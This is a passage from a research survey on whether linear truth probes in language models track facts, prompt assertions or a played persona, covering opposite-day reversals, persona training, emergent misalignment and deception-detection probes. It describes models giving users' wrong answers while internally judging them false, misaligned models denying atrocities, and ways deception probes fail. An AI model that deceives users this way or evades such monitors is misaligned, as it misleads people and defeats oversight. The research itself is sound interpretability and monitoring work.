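E3 is low if the probe follows what the prompt asserts, because a supporting premise should stop raising the estimate once it is labeled incorrect. E4 is low if the probe follows the model's own view of the premise, because the label should then make no difference. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 with no premises, 0.9 with premises labeled correct and 0.6 with premises labeled incorrect. PE is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, E3 is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.4 = 0.25 and E4 is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.75, so this probe mostly follows the prompt. E3 and E4 can't both be 0 for a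 probe that responds to premises.

The table gives results for logistic-regression probes trained on prompts with affirmed premises. The estimates are averages over answers that the premises support. The probes use the layers where they were most accurate, which are between 17 and 21.

| Data and model | Premises called correct | Premises called incorrect | No premises | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
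| Science questions, Llama-2-7B | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Science questions, Llama-2-13B | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Picture descriptions, Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Picture descriptions, Llama-2-13B | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

The premises of the science questions are true, and the models had probably learned many of them in training. Calling the premises incorrect in the prompt still removed most of their effect on the probes, so these probes mainly followed the prompt.

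The picture descriptions gave the opposite result. A typical premise is "Four children are playing in some water", which supports "The children are wet", and labelling the premise incorrect made little difference. The model can't see the picture, so it has no independent view of what the children are doing. The low E4 therefore probably doesn't mean, as it is supposed to, that the model relies on its own view of the premise. These probes seem more likely to respond to the overlap in content between premise and answer, whatever the label.

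Irrelevant text also changed the probes' estimates. On the science questions, random letters changed the estimates of a probe trained without premises about as much as the real premises did with Llama-2-7B, and 1.8 times as much with Llama-2-13B. When the probe was trained on prompts with premises, random letters had about half the effect of the real premises. Part of the probes' apparent response to a prompt's content is therefore a response to any added text.

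Reading a different layer apparently doesn't avoid the problem, since Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was accurate and also ignored the premises. Even probes trained without premises responded to them. In the later layers of the open model OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive than the base version to whether the prompt called a premise correct.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the probe's direction to draw conclusions. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they moved the activations at the end of each affirmed premise towards "false". The probe then gave lower estimates for answers that the premises support and higher ones for answers they contradict, with changes of up to about ten percentage points. The direction therefore affects how the model processes later statements. But this doesn't settle whether the model accepts the premises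 as real, because a model continuing a story also has to draw conclusions from what the story says.

### Context can turn the truth direction without reversing it

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how much a passage of text changes the direction that separates true from false. They instructed four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. For each statement, they subtracted the activation just before a false completion from the activation just before a true one. This gave one vector with the passage, v_c, and one without it, v_nc. The angle between them is

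θ = arccos[v_c · v_nc / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_nc‖)]

The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and most similar in the middle ones. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In three of the models, the angle for contradicting passages grew again in the later layers.

A turn of this kind does not reverse the probe's ranking if the angle is below 90 degrees. If we used v_nc as a probe for its own statement, it would still score the true completion above the false one, because the cosine of the angle would be positive.

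The truth direction can also change when nothing in the prompt contradicts the facts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes trained on plain statements with probes trained on prompts that ask the model to judge correctness. On tasks that require recalling facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular in early and middle layers. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. Probes trained without the instruction did worse on prompts that included it, and much worse in some layers, but they did not fail completely. A request to judge correctness hardly introduces a rival viewpoint, so a change in direction is weak evidence that a probe is tracking one, and a reversal is more informative.

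### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did find reversals. They used Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model, and yes-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They completed each question with both answers and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". Logistic regression on general questions, with no earlier conversation in the prompt, gave them a "factuality" direction. They summarised its performance with a margin score:

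margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the other answer, and the sum runs over all the questions. If the factual answer scores +2 and the other −1, the question contributes 3. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and +1, the question contributes −2. A negative total means the probe mostly scores the wrong answers higher. Lowering both scores equally doesn't change the margin.

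In the simplest test, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including one in which the model confirms that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on new questions shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. Qwen3-14B gave similar but noisier results.

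The model's assessment is very unlikely to have changed here. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. To be wrong that consistently about new questions, the model has to use information about the right answers. So the probe was probably following the answer the prompt called for, as in Jayabahu's ally-and-rival game.

Lampinen and colleagues reached much the same conclusion and retrained the probe, adding opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data and labelling the answers according to the facts. Like the rival trials in Jayabahu's mixed-fitted probes, these examples should push the weight α on the routed value towards zero.

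### Conversations that reverse the retrained probe

The researchers then tested the retrained probe on two long conversations. In one, from earlier research by Murray Shanahan and Beth Singler, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had not generated either conversation, but the researchers presented the model's side to it as its own earlier messages.

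The probe continued to prefer the factual answers to general questions. On questions related to each conversation, the margin became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Accuracy of Gemma 3 27B | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
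| Consciousness questions | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakra questions | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The results on general facts rule out the possibility that a long prompt simply stops the probe from working. The margin also reversed when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, so the effect did not depend on replies written for it. The pattern was fairly stable from the first layers where the probe was reliable, about a third of the way through the model, to the last.

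A weakness of the consciousness test is that a model's denials of having experiences are labeled factual, although whether models have experiences is disputed. The chakra questions have clearer answers, and on those the model went from mostly right to always wrong.

Larger models showed stronger effects. The reversals were similar but somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. The smallest model may represent its view more robustly, but it may just be worse at using a long context.

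Contrast-consistent search (CCS) had the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues trained 100 CCS probes and kept the 70 that were at least 90% accurate on general questions with no conversation. On the consciousness and chakra questions, these probes were usually better than chance before the conversations but often at or below chance afterwards. Unlike logistic regression, they also often fell below chance on general questions. It isn't surprising that CCS did worse, since it had no labelled opposite-day examples to learn from.

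### Playing a role or changing an assessment

These reversals are harder to explain than the one on opposite day because of the retraining. If a probe's score had only two parts, one that follows the routed value and one that follows the actual value, and retraining had removed the first, a new reversal would have to come from the second. That would mean the conversation had changed the model's assessment of chakras.

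But a model can depart from the facts in more than one way. On opposite day, it has to find the right answer and invert it. When it plays someone who believes in chakras, it doesn't have to invert anything, because the answer follows from the role. Playing that role may change the activations along directions that never varied in the opposite-day examples, so the retrained probe could still be following a role. I think this explanation is more likely, mainly because of what happened when the model played two roles.

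In that experiment, two copies of a language model argued about whether they are conscious, and the probe's margin moved back and forth as the model took each side. By the later messages, the model had read arguments from both sides, and the main change from one message to the next was which side it was playing. If the probe were tracking the model's beliefs, the model would have to be revising its view with every message. But the most recent argument also changed each time, so recency could explain part of the effect. A better test would keep the text of the argument fixed and change only which speaker answers the question.

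A related test added one exchange to the chakra conversation. The user told the model that it had been under evaluation and asked it to review its replies, and the model criticised them. The margin on chakra questions moved substantially back towards the factual answers but didn't become positive. A model might well reconsider after such a review, so the result fits both readings. The margin on general questions unexpectedly shrank, although the model's accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.

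Lampinen and colleagues also favour the role-play explanation over a change in the model's knowledge. They acknowledge that they tested few conversations and did not establish a mechanism. Asking the question might change the role the model is playing. They also read activations from after the answer, which can't show that the direction influences the answer.

They therefore ran a separate steering experiment with activations from just before the answer. They found a direction that pushed Gemma towards "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same direction pushed its answers to chakra questions towards "No". After the consciousness conversation, the direction still pushed towards "Yes". An intervention's effect can change with the context, though it doesn't always, so testing it on one long conversation doesn't tell us what it will do in another.

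### Why stories are awkward for the simplest account

Lampinen and colleagues also tested conversations in which the model writes a story at a user's request. After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the probe's margin on related questions hardly changed. After a story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name, the margin changed somewhat more, but still much less than after the other conversations.

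This result is a problem for the simplest version of the claim that probes follow viewpoints. A story is about as explicit a frame as a text can provide. In the companion study by Steele and colleagues, small models used largely shared directions for values in films, dreams and hypotheticals. If a probe followed whichever frame the context set up, it should have treated the sun's inhabitants as real.

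A possible reply is that a story can make a fictional frame available without selecting it. A question asked after the story may work like the unmarked ending "The cup is", which models treated as a question about reality. The story has ended, the user is addressing the assistant, and nothing in the question refers to the fiction. The selected frame would then be reality, so a probe that follows the selected frame would give the same output as one that follows the facts.

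The conversations differ because the model's own earlier messages express the false view. When the user then asks "Do you experience qualia?", "you" most naturally refers to the character who has been claiming to experience them. This would also explain the intermediate result for the second story, because sharing a name with the main character makes it less clear whom "you" refers to.

This reply can explain any result, because whenever a probe stays with the facts, we can say that the question must have selected reality. We therefore need to establish the selected frame without relying on the probe, most simply from the model's answer. Lampinen and colleagues' accuracy table covers opposite day and the two conversations but not the stories. An easy test would be to follow the same story with two questions, "In the story, does anyone live inside the sun?" and "In reality, does anyone live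 inside the sun?", and check both the answers and the probe. If the probe's output changed with the first phrase, the reply would be right. If it didn't, explicit fiction would be a real exception to the claim that probes follow the selected viewpoint.

### Fictional and invented statements

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show that probes are much more stable than answers. It compares familiar fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, with statements about invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." It tests 21 open models on cities, medical treatments and word definitions.

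In the behavioural test, the model read 100 fictional or invented statements and then had to say whether a statement about the real world was true, false or neither. The retraction rate is the share of true statements the model had called true without the extra 100 in the prompt, but no longer called true with them. If a model first calls 1,000 true statements true and then no longer calls 510 of them true, the rate is 0.51.

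| Median retraction rate across models | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names that resemble real ones | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented names that resemble fictional ones | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fiction, including claims false in the story | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fiction, only claims true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

For probes, the rates were below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medical treatments and 0.08 for word definitions. Dies and colleagues kept the original activations and retrained the probe with fictional or invented statements labelled as true. They never ran the probes on activations from prompts with the extra statements, so the experiment doesn't show that the models' internal assessment stayed the same while their answers changed.

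The low rates therefore show that we can redraw the probe's boundary to include Bikini Bottom without pushing many real facts outside it. They don't measure how a context full of invented cities affects the activations. Jayabahu recommends controls that separate a change in the probe from a change in the activations. The useful control here would be to run the original probe, without retraining it, on the prompts with 100 extra statements.

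The behavioural rates also need some care, because an answer of "neither true nor false" counts as a retraction. A model that has just read 100 statements about places that don't exist may choose that answer more readily. This could reflect a change in how the model understands the task rather than in what it takes to be true.

### A false fact in the system prompt

Other evidence suggests that a false statement in the prompt often doesn't change the model's assessment. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted to train models to accept any fact placed in a special field of the prompt. For comparison, they tested the unmodified Qwen3-8B, which treated false facts in this field as its own knowledge in only 9% of answers to simple questions. When it did go along with a false fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from.

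They also used a Jacobian lens to measure how strongly the model's activations pointed to words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect". The lens is a linear map that converts a middle-layer activation into scores for words the model might be disposed to produce. In the unmodified model, these words scored well above their usual level when the prompt contained a false fact. Most of this measurement used answers that a trained model had written as though the fact were true, but the result was similar when the unmodified model only read the prompt.

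Training could remove the signal. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant false fact in the special field before each document. When they put a new false fact in that field, the words for falsehood appeared about as rarely as they did with a true one. So a prompt can apparently change how a model registers a claim, at least if the model has been trained extensively to accept what that part of the prompt contains.

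We can't infer from this what happened after the chakra conversation, which was much longer and involved a larger model that had seemingly made the false claims itself. But the lens could help distinguish the two explanations. If words for falsehood still appeared while Gemma defended chakras, the probe's reversal would probably reflect a role the model was playing. If they disappeared, it would be more plausible that the model's assessment had changed.

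### When a user pushes back

*Not One Belief* studies a more ordinary context, in which a user responds to a model's answer. The study trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a quiz question was right from the model's last-layer activations, averaged over the words of the answer. It then kept the probe fixed while the user asked again, agreed, or proposed a right or wrong alternative. It also recorded P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true.

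| Qwen2.5-7B on 200 quiz questions | Change in probe's output | Change in P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| User asks again, answer stays wrong | +0.38 | +0.01 |
| User supplies the right answer, model adopts it | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| User supplies a wrong answer, model drops a right one | −0.35 | −0.85 |

A probe that tracks truth should rise in the second row and fall in the third, and this one did. But it also rose in the first row, where the answer was as wrong as before and the user had provided no new information. It rose by about as much even when the model repeated its answer word for word, so it may partly detect that the model is sticking to what it has already said.

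The third row also counts against the idea that the probe simply follows the answer the model gives. The model had adopted the wrong answer, so the score from such a probe should have stayed high. The large fall in P(True) suggests that the model gave the user's answer while still judging it to be false. In these cases, persuasion seems to have changed the model's answer more than its judgment, and the probe's score partly reflected the difference.

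The rise on wrong answers is less general than it first appeared. When the probe was tested on questions not used in its training, the rise after the user asked again was 0.32 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 on Llama-3-8B. The rise did not persist on four other models, and on Mistral-7B and Phi-4 the change was negative. *Not One Belief* also describes an August 2026 study by Sarkar and colleagues in which one language model's assertion shifted another model's linear representation of whether a proposition was true. This is a similar result in a different setting, and it also leaves open what the shift represents.

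The probe became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the user argued for a wrong answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC on questions it had not seen fell from 0.85 to 0.65. The AUROC of P(True) stayed at about 0.86, so asking the model whether its answer was true worked better after this kind of pressure than reading the frozen probe.

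## Truth probes when the model speaks as someone else

A prompt can also change the viewpoint openly, by telling the model to speak as a particular person. Two studies from 2026 tested truth probes in this situation, and both included Llama 3.3 70B. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black) found that when a model played a historical figure, a probe still scored that figure's mistaken beliefs as false. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many published probes fail when a model plays someone who denies basic facts. Both results can be right, because the studies used different text, probed different tokens and measured different things.

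### Claims that Darwin would have accepted

Sturgeon and colleagues chose historical figures because we can be fairly sure what such people would have got wrong. They used 15 personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each one, a Claude model wrote 120 statements in each of four categories:

| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
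| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of falsehood. A probe that tracks the facts should score them alike, while one that tracks Darwin's viewpoint should score the statement about the aether higher once the model is playing him.

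The researchers induced each persona in four ways, from lightest to heaviest:

- A system prompt described the person, the period and the style of speech.
- The prompt contained up to 32 biographical questions and answers that didn't name the person.
- The researchers fine-tuned the model on in-character answers to 300 questions.
- They applied the method of *Open Character Training* (2025), which starts from a handwritten description of a character. The model learns to prefer answers that fit the description, and then trains on generated text in which it reflects on itself.

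According to a Claude judge, Llama adopted the persona in all its answers with a system prompt and in 98% after fine-tuning, but in only 50% when given 32 biographical facts. So if the probe's scores hardly change under the system prompt or after fine-tuning, a failure to adopt the persona isn't the reason.

The probe was a logistic regression trained on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements, with no chat formatting. To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled its raw score s:

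calibrated score = (s − μ_F) / (μ_T − μ_F)

Here μ_F is the average raw score of false statements and μ_T that of true ones, so a typical falsehood has a calibrated score of 0 and a typical truth has a score of 1. If the averages are −2 and +3, and training moves a false claim's raw score from −1.5 to −1.25, its calibrated score rises from 0.10 to 0.15, a lift of 0.05.

Persona fine-tuning raised the truth-probe scores of the persona's false beliefs by only about a twentieth of the distance from a typical falsehood to a typical truth. The model also seldom defended these beliefs when challenged. Playing Darwin, it asserted that the aether carries light, but when the user asked whether it was sure, it withdrew the claim and apologised for straying outside Darwin's field. Across the 15 personas, the fine-tuned Llama model stood by such claims in 14% of challenges, compared with 65% for true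 claims that the persona would accept.

The challenge test comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which measured how deeply models hold implanted facts. The paper also found that prompts have shallow effects on Llama 3.3 70B. A persuasive prompt could get the model to use a false fact in practical tasks, such as writing code for an oven, but the model often abandoned the fact under pressure.

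### The protection gap

The probe's raw scores do show some influence from the persona, which Sturgeon and colleagues call protection:

protection gap = Δ(falsehoods the persona would accept) − Δ(falsehoods the persona would reject)

Each Δ is the change in the probe's average raw score when the model takes on the persona. The raw score is the log-odds that a logistic-regression probe computes before σ converts it to a probability.

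With a system prompt, at layer 30 of Llama, scores fell by 0.91 for falsehoods that the persona would accept and by 1.88 for other falsehoods, a gap of 0.97. If one statement of each kind had started at −1, a probability of 27%, the accepted one would have ended at 13% and the rejected one at 5%. So the probe lowers its scores for the persona's beliefs less than for other falsehoods, but it doesn't start to score them as true. Scores for modern truths fell by 1.73 in the same test, which suggests that much of the change is a general drop in scores.

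At layer 56, the average gap was 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.93 after fine-tuning, 0.46 with 32 biographical facts and 0.56 after character training. These numbers can't be compared with a calibrated lift of 0.05, because they are on a different scale.

On Llama, part of the gap has little to do with the particular persona. Thirty-two biographical facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88 at layer 30, while facts about the other personas produced 0.67 and unrelated encyclopedia facts produced about 0.33. But on the smaller Qwen3-8B, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap. Llama's layer 30 results also deserve less weight than its layer 56 results, because the probe did no better than chance on chat-formatted text at layers 24 to 30 but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56.

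They also checked whether the truth probe was just detecting what the persona would say. A separate linear probe could distinguish the two kinds of falsehood with 95% accuracy, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's (a cosine of −0.003). This is good evidence that the two probes measure different things. The second probe's accuracy also means that the activations contain information about which falsehoods the persona would accept, and a truth probe trained on other data might detect it.

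### Character training and emergent misalignment

Open Character Training had a larger effect than ordinary persona fine-tuning. In Llama, it raised the probe's calibrated scores for the persona's false beliefs more than its scores for other falsehoods, by 0.124 at layer 30 and 0.201 at layer 56. Ordinary persona fine-tuning showed no such effect at layer 56 (−0.029). After character training, the model also defended these beliefs 62% of the time when challenged.

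The size of the effect depends heavily on how we measure it. The figures of 0.124 and 0.201 come from probes retrained on each character-trained model. The original probe, unchanged, gave only 0.04 at layer 56. Keeping its direction but recalculating the averages for true and false statements gave 0.39. All three methods found an effect in the same direction, but they leave it unclear whether character training changed the model's assessment slightly or substantially.

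The largest shift came from models with no historical persona. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour to behave badly in unrelated areas. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly used models trained on bad medical advice and scored them on 13 kinds of statement. On Llama, scores for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the leaders responsible rose by an average of 0.28, while scores for simple factual falsehoods rose by only 0.01.

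Ranking 0.05, 0.124 and 0.28 as degrees of belief is risky because they describe different statements and sometimes different layers or comparisons. Some statements in the last group mix facts with values, such as a claim that a dictator was a visionary leader. But the atrocity denials make factual claims, and their probe scores rose the most in all three models tested. The original model's probe showed an even larger rise, so retraining the probe didn't create the effect.

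Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview. The behavioural evidence is mixed. When challenged, the misaligned Llama model defended harmful falsehoods 56% of the time and ordinary truths 35% of the time, which fits a change of worldview. But misaligned models also defended false claims at high rates on harmless topics where the probe's scores had hardly changed.

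In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent events, one at a time, and used a truth probe to compare the true version of each event with the implanted one. The more the probe still favoured the truth after training, the more misaligned the model was on unrelated questions, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions. For 11 of the 12 facts, instructing the model to assert the falsehood caused more misalignment than describing a coherent world in which it was true.

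In this experiment, the misaligned model asserted things the probe scored as false, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues found that the probe scores of misaligned claims had moved towards true. The findings are compatible because this experiment tested facts that the training had contradicted, while Sturgeon and colleagues tested claims about other subjects. A model trained on bad medical advice might keep its medical knowledge and still change its assessment of atrocities. Testing both kinds of claim in one model would show whether this happens.

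### Answers from flat-earthers and wizards

Von Klinski and colleagues wanted falsehoods that models had written themselves. They used 15 personas, including present-day people (such as flat-earthers), fictional characters (such as a Harry Potter wizard) and historical types (such as a phrenologist). The system prompt described the persona without saying how to answer any question. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the persona and once as the ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers. The researchers kept only questions on which every model was right as the assistant and clearly wrong as the persona.

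They then tested eight published probes, one of them in two versions:

| Probe | Training examples | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | True and false statements, without chat formatting | Last token of the statement |
| Facts in chat | The same statements, as the model's reply | Marker that ends the reply |
| Honesty contrast | True statements after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | All but the last five |
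| Honesty classifier | Almost the same, but with logistic regression | All but the last five |
| Role-play | Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | The reply |
| Follow-up | Honest and deceptive answers, then "Did you lie?" | The yes or no that follows |
| Paired answers | A true and a false reply to the same prompt | Last token of the answer |
| Helpful AI | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | The yes or no |
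| Being deceptive | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | The reply |

The first two use Marks and Tegmark's statements, and the follow-up probe comes from Cooney and colleagues. Andy Zou and colleagues developed the honesty contrast, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave developed the paired-answer probe, and Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues developed the helpful-AI probe. The other three come from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

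In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. Most of the probes reached AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. Jayabahu showed that this is a real danger, because probes trained to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one could still do so while reading inserted replies that stated no value and so contained no lie.

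The shared-persona test removes this clue by placing each answer after the persona's prompt, as if the model had given it in character. For example, the conspiracy theorist's prompt is followed in one case by the answer that the Moon landing was real, and in another by the answer that it took place on a film set.

| AUROC | Llama, own prompts | Llama, shared persona | Gemma 3, shared persona | Gemma 4, shared persona |
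|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.823 | 0.626 |
| Facts in chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 |
| Honesty contrast | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.201 | 0.547 |
| Honesty classifier | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.751 | 0.838 |
| Follow-up | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.171 |
| Paired answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
| Helpful AI | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.116 | 0.916 |
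| Being deceptive | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.500 | 0.471 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe separated true and false answers perfectly under their own prompts, but under the shared persona it scored the false answer higher in most pairs. Among the earlier probes, only the paired-answer probe stayed above 0.9 on all three models, possibly because its training data already contrasted true and false replies to the same prompt.

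Inserting an answer the model wouldn't have given could also disturb a probe. The researchers tested this on Llama by placing both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt. The follow-up probe scored 0.991, so the unfamiliar text can't explain its failure.

### Response likelihood and obedience

When a prompt tells a model to play a flat-earther, the answer "the Earth is round" is unlikely, violates the instruction, and contradicts the persona's belief. A probe that ranks it below "the Earth is flat" could be tracking any of these three properties, so Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate dataset for each.

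In the likelihood set, the model reads a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. By the last question, it assigns the wrong answer a higher probability in every pair. On Llama, most earlier probes still ranked the true answer higher, and only the honesty classifier fell below 0.5, at 0.399. On Gemma 4, the honesty contrast scored only 0.302. The quiz doesn't completely isolate likelihood, because the wrong answer also earns points.

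The compliance set is the arithmetic test described earlier, in which only the incorrect answer follows the formatting rule. On Llama, eight of the nine earlier probes scored between 0.032 and 0.393. The ninth, the being-deceptive probe, scored 0.956, but it ranks answers backwards in several other tests, so its score here may not mean that it detects truth.

The facts-in-chat probe scored 1.000 on the quiz, where it ranked the true answer higher even though the model gave it very low probability. On the formatting test, the same probe ranked most pairs backwards. Likelihood alone therefore can't explain why it ranked the incorrect answer in the right format higher, and obedience is the better explanation. Results were less consistent for the Gemma models. The paired-answer probe scored 0.989 on the formatting test with Gemma 3 and 0.355 with Gemma 4.

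### Nora's arithmetic

The third dataset is the most direct test so far of whether a probe treats agreement with a character's belief as truth. The system prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and rejects 42. It adds that this describes her view and doesn't require any particular answer. The user asks for the product, and the researchers insert either 42 or 13 as the reply, in the same required sentence. Both replies follow the instructions. The dataset has 100 such pairs.

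| AUROC on Nora's arithmetic | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 0.621 | 0.906 | 0.001 |
| Facts in chat | 0.791 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Honesty contrast | 1.000 | 0.601 | 1.000 |
| Honesty classifier | 0.747 | 0.179 | 0.883 |
| Role-play | 0.640 | 0.974 | 0.935 |
| Follow-up | 0.993 | 0.799 | 1.000 |
| Paired answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Helpful AI | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.001 |
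| Being deceptive | 0.000 | 0.160 | 0.382 |
| New probe | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Of the 27 results for earlier probes, 13 are 0.9 or higher and seven are below 0.5. A character's belief can therefore completely reverse a probe's ranking, but often does not.

The clearest case of reversal is the plain-facts probe on Gemma 4. It scored 0.001 on Nora's arithmetic but 0.592 on the quiz and 0.514 on the formatting test, so neither likelihood nor obedience explains the reversal. The facts-in-chat probe on Gemma 3 is harder to interpret. It scored 0.000 on Nora's arithmetic and 0.836 on the quiz, which is evidence against likelihood as the explanation, but it also scored 0.035 on the formatting test. It may have been tracking Nora's belief, or something that her belief and an obedient answer have in common.

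The facts-in-chat probe scored 0.791, 0.000 and 1.000 on the three models, even though it was trained on the same statements each time. We would expect this from the two-part score described earlier, because training on plain statements doesn't determine its weights. The researchers also chose a layer separately for each model, which could explain some of the variation.

The test doesn't fully establish that these probes track beliefs. The prompt mentions both numbers, so a probe couldn't pass just by detecting a number that appeared earlier. But it could pass by detecting that the prompt links 13 to 7 × 6, without registering that the link is Nora's opinion. A useful control would have the model play Nora while attributing the same mistake to her brother. Von Klinski and colleagues also don't report which answer the models would have given as Nora, or the probability they assigned to each,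 so we can't tell which viewpoint the models were about to report.

The prompt gives Nora a belief but leaves open whether the reply should express it, which matters for the routing account. The dataset therefore tests whether a probe follows the value attributed to Nora, here 13, but not whether it follows the value the model is about to report.

A probe's score on Nora's arithmetic is also a poor predictor of how well it will work when a model is playing a persona in earnest. Across the nine earlier probes, the correlation between the Nora scores and the shared-persona scores is −0.10 on Llama, 0.08 on Gemma 3 and −0.30 on Gemma 4. On Gemma 4, the helpful-AI probe scored 0.001 on Nora and 0.916 with the shared personas, while the follow-up probe scored 1.000 and 0.171. The follow-up probe also scored almost perfectly on the quiz and the formatting test, so none of the three suspected causes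 explains its low score with the shared personas. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other causes probably remain to be found.

### What improved the new probe

The new probe's training data combine facts-in-chat statements with the earlier questions whose system prompt demands the wrong answer. All three models assigned the demanded answer more than 99% of the total probability of "Yes" and "No", so the training labels penalise a probe for tracking how likely an answer is, as well as for tracking whether it obeys the system prompt.

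The probe trained against demanded answers ranked almost every pair correctly on Nora's arithmetic, although none of its training examples contains a character with mistaken beliefs. On Gemma 3, the facts-in-chat probe had ranked every pair backwards, so training against demanded answers apparently removed whatever signal had reversed the rankings. But Nora's belief and a demanded answer can't be the same signal in every model, because on Gemma 4 the facts-in-chat probe scored 1.000 on Nora's arithmetic and 0.044 on the formatting test.

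The researchers also tested on Llama how much each change from the plain-facts probe contributed:

| Version | Shared persona | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts, read at the end of the statement | 0.607 | 0.621 |
| Read at the marker that ends the reply | 0.898 | 0.465 |
| Chat formatting added | 0.885 | 0.791 |
| Questions demanding the wrong answer added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement on the personas' answers came from reading a different token. This didn't help with Nora, where the improvement came from changes to the training data.

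On each model, in both persona tests, the new probe scored lowest on a fictional character. With the shared persona, it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 for the Harry Potter wizard, compared with 0.992 and 0.854 for the flat-earther. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on so much text about these consistent fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about reality. Some questions may also be confusing in themselves, such as whether a winged horse is a living animal.

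### Whose statement, and which token

The studies differ in who makes the false claim. Sturgeon and colleagues put it in the user's turn, as von Klinski and colleagues point out, while the later study put it in the model's own reply. When a model playing Darwin reads a user's remark about the aether, it isn't yet answering as Darwin. A probe might therefore score the remark by the facts, even if it would score the model's own reply by Darwin's views. This is an inference from the routing account, and putting the same claims in both places would test it.

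Studies without personas don't identify one best token for every probe to read. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that reading the last token of an answer worked best for truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.957 on a LLaMA model. Averaging over the answer's tokens lowered the AUROC by 0.016, and using the highest-scoring token lowered it by 0.051. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues against any fixed position, because the model may not carry the truth signal to the end of a statement. It also found that ordinary probes confidently classify early words such as "the city of" as true or false, before the text has claimed anything.

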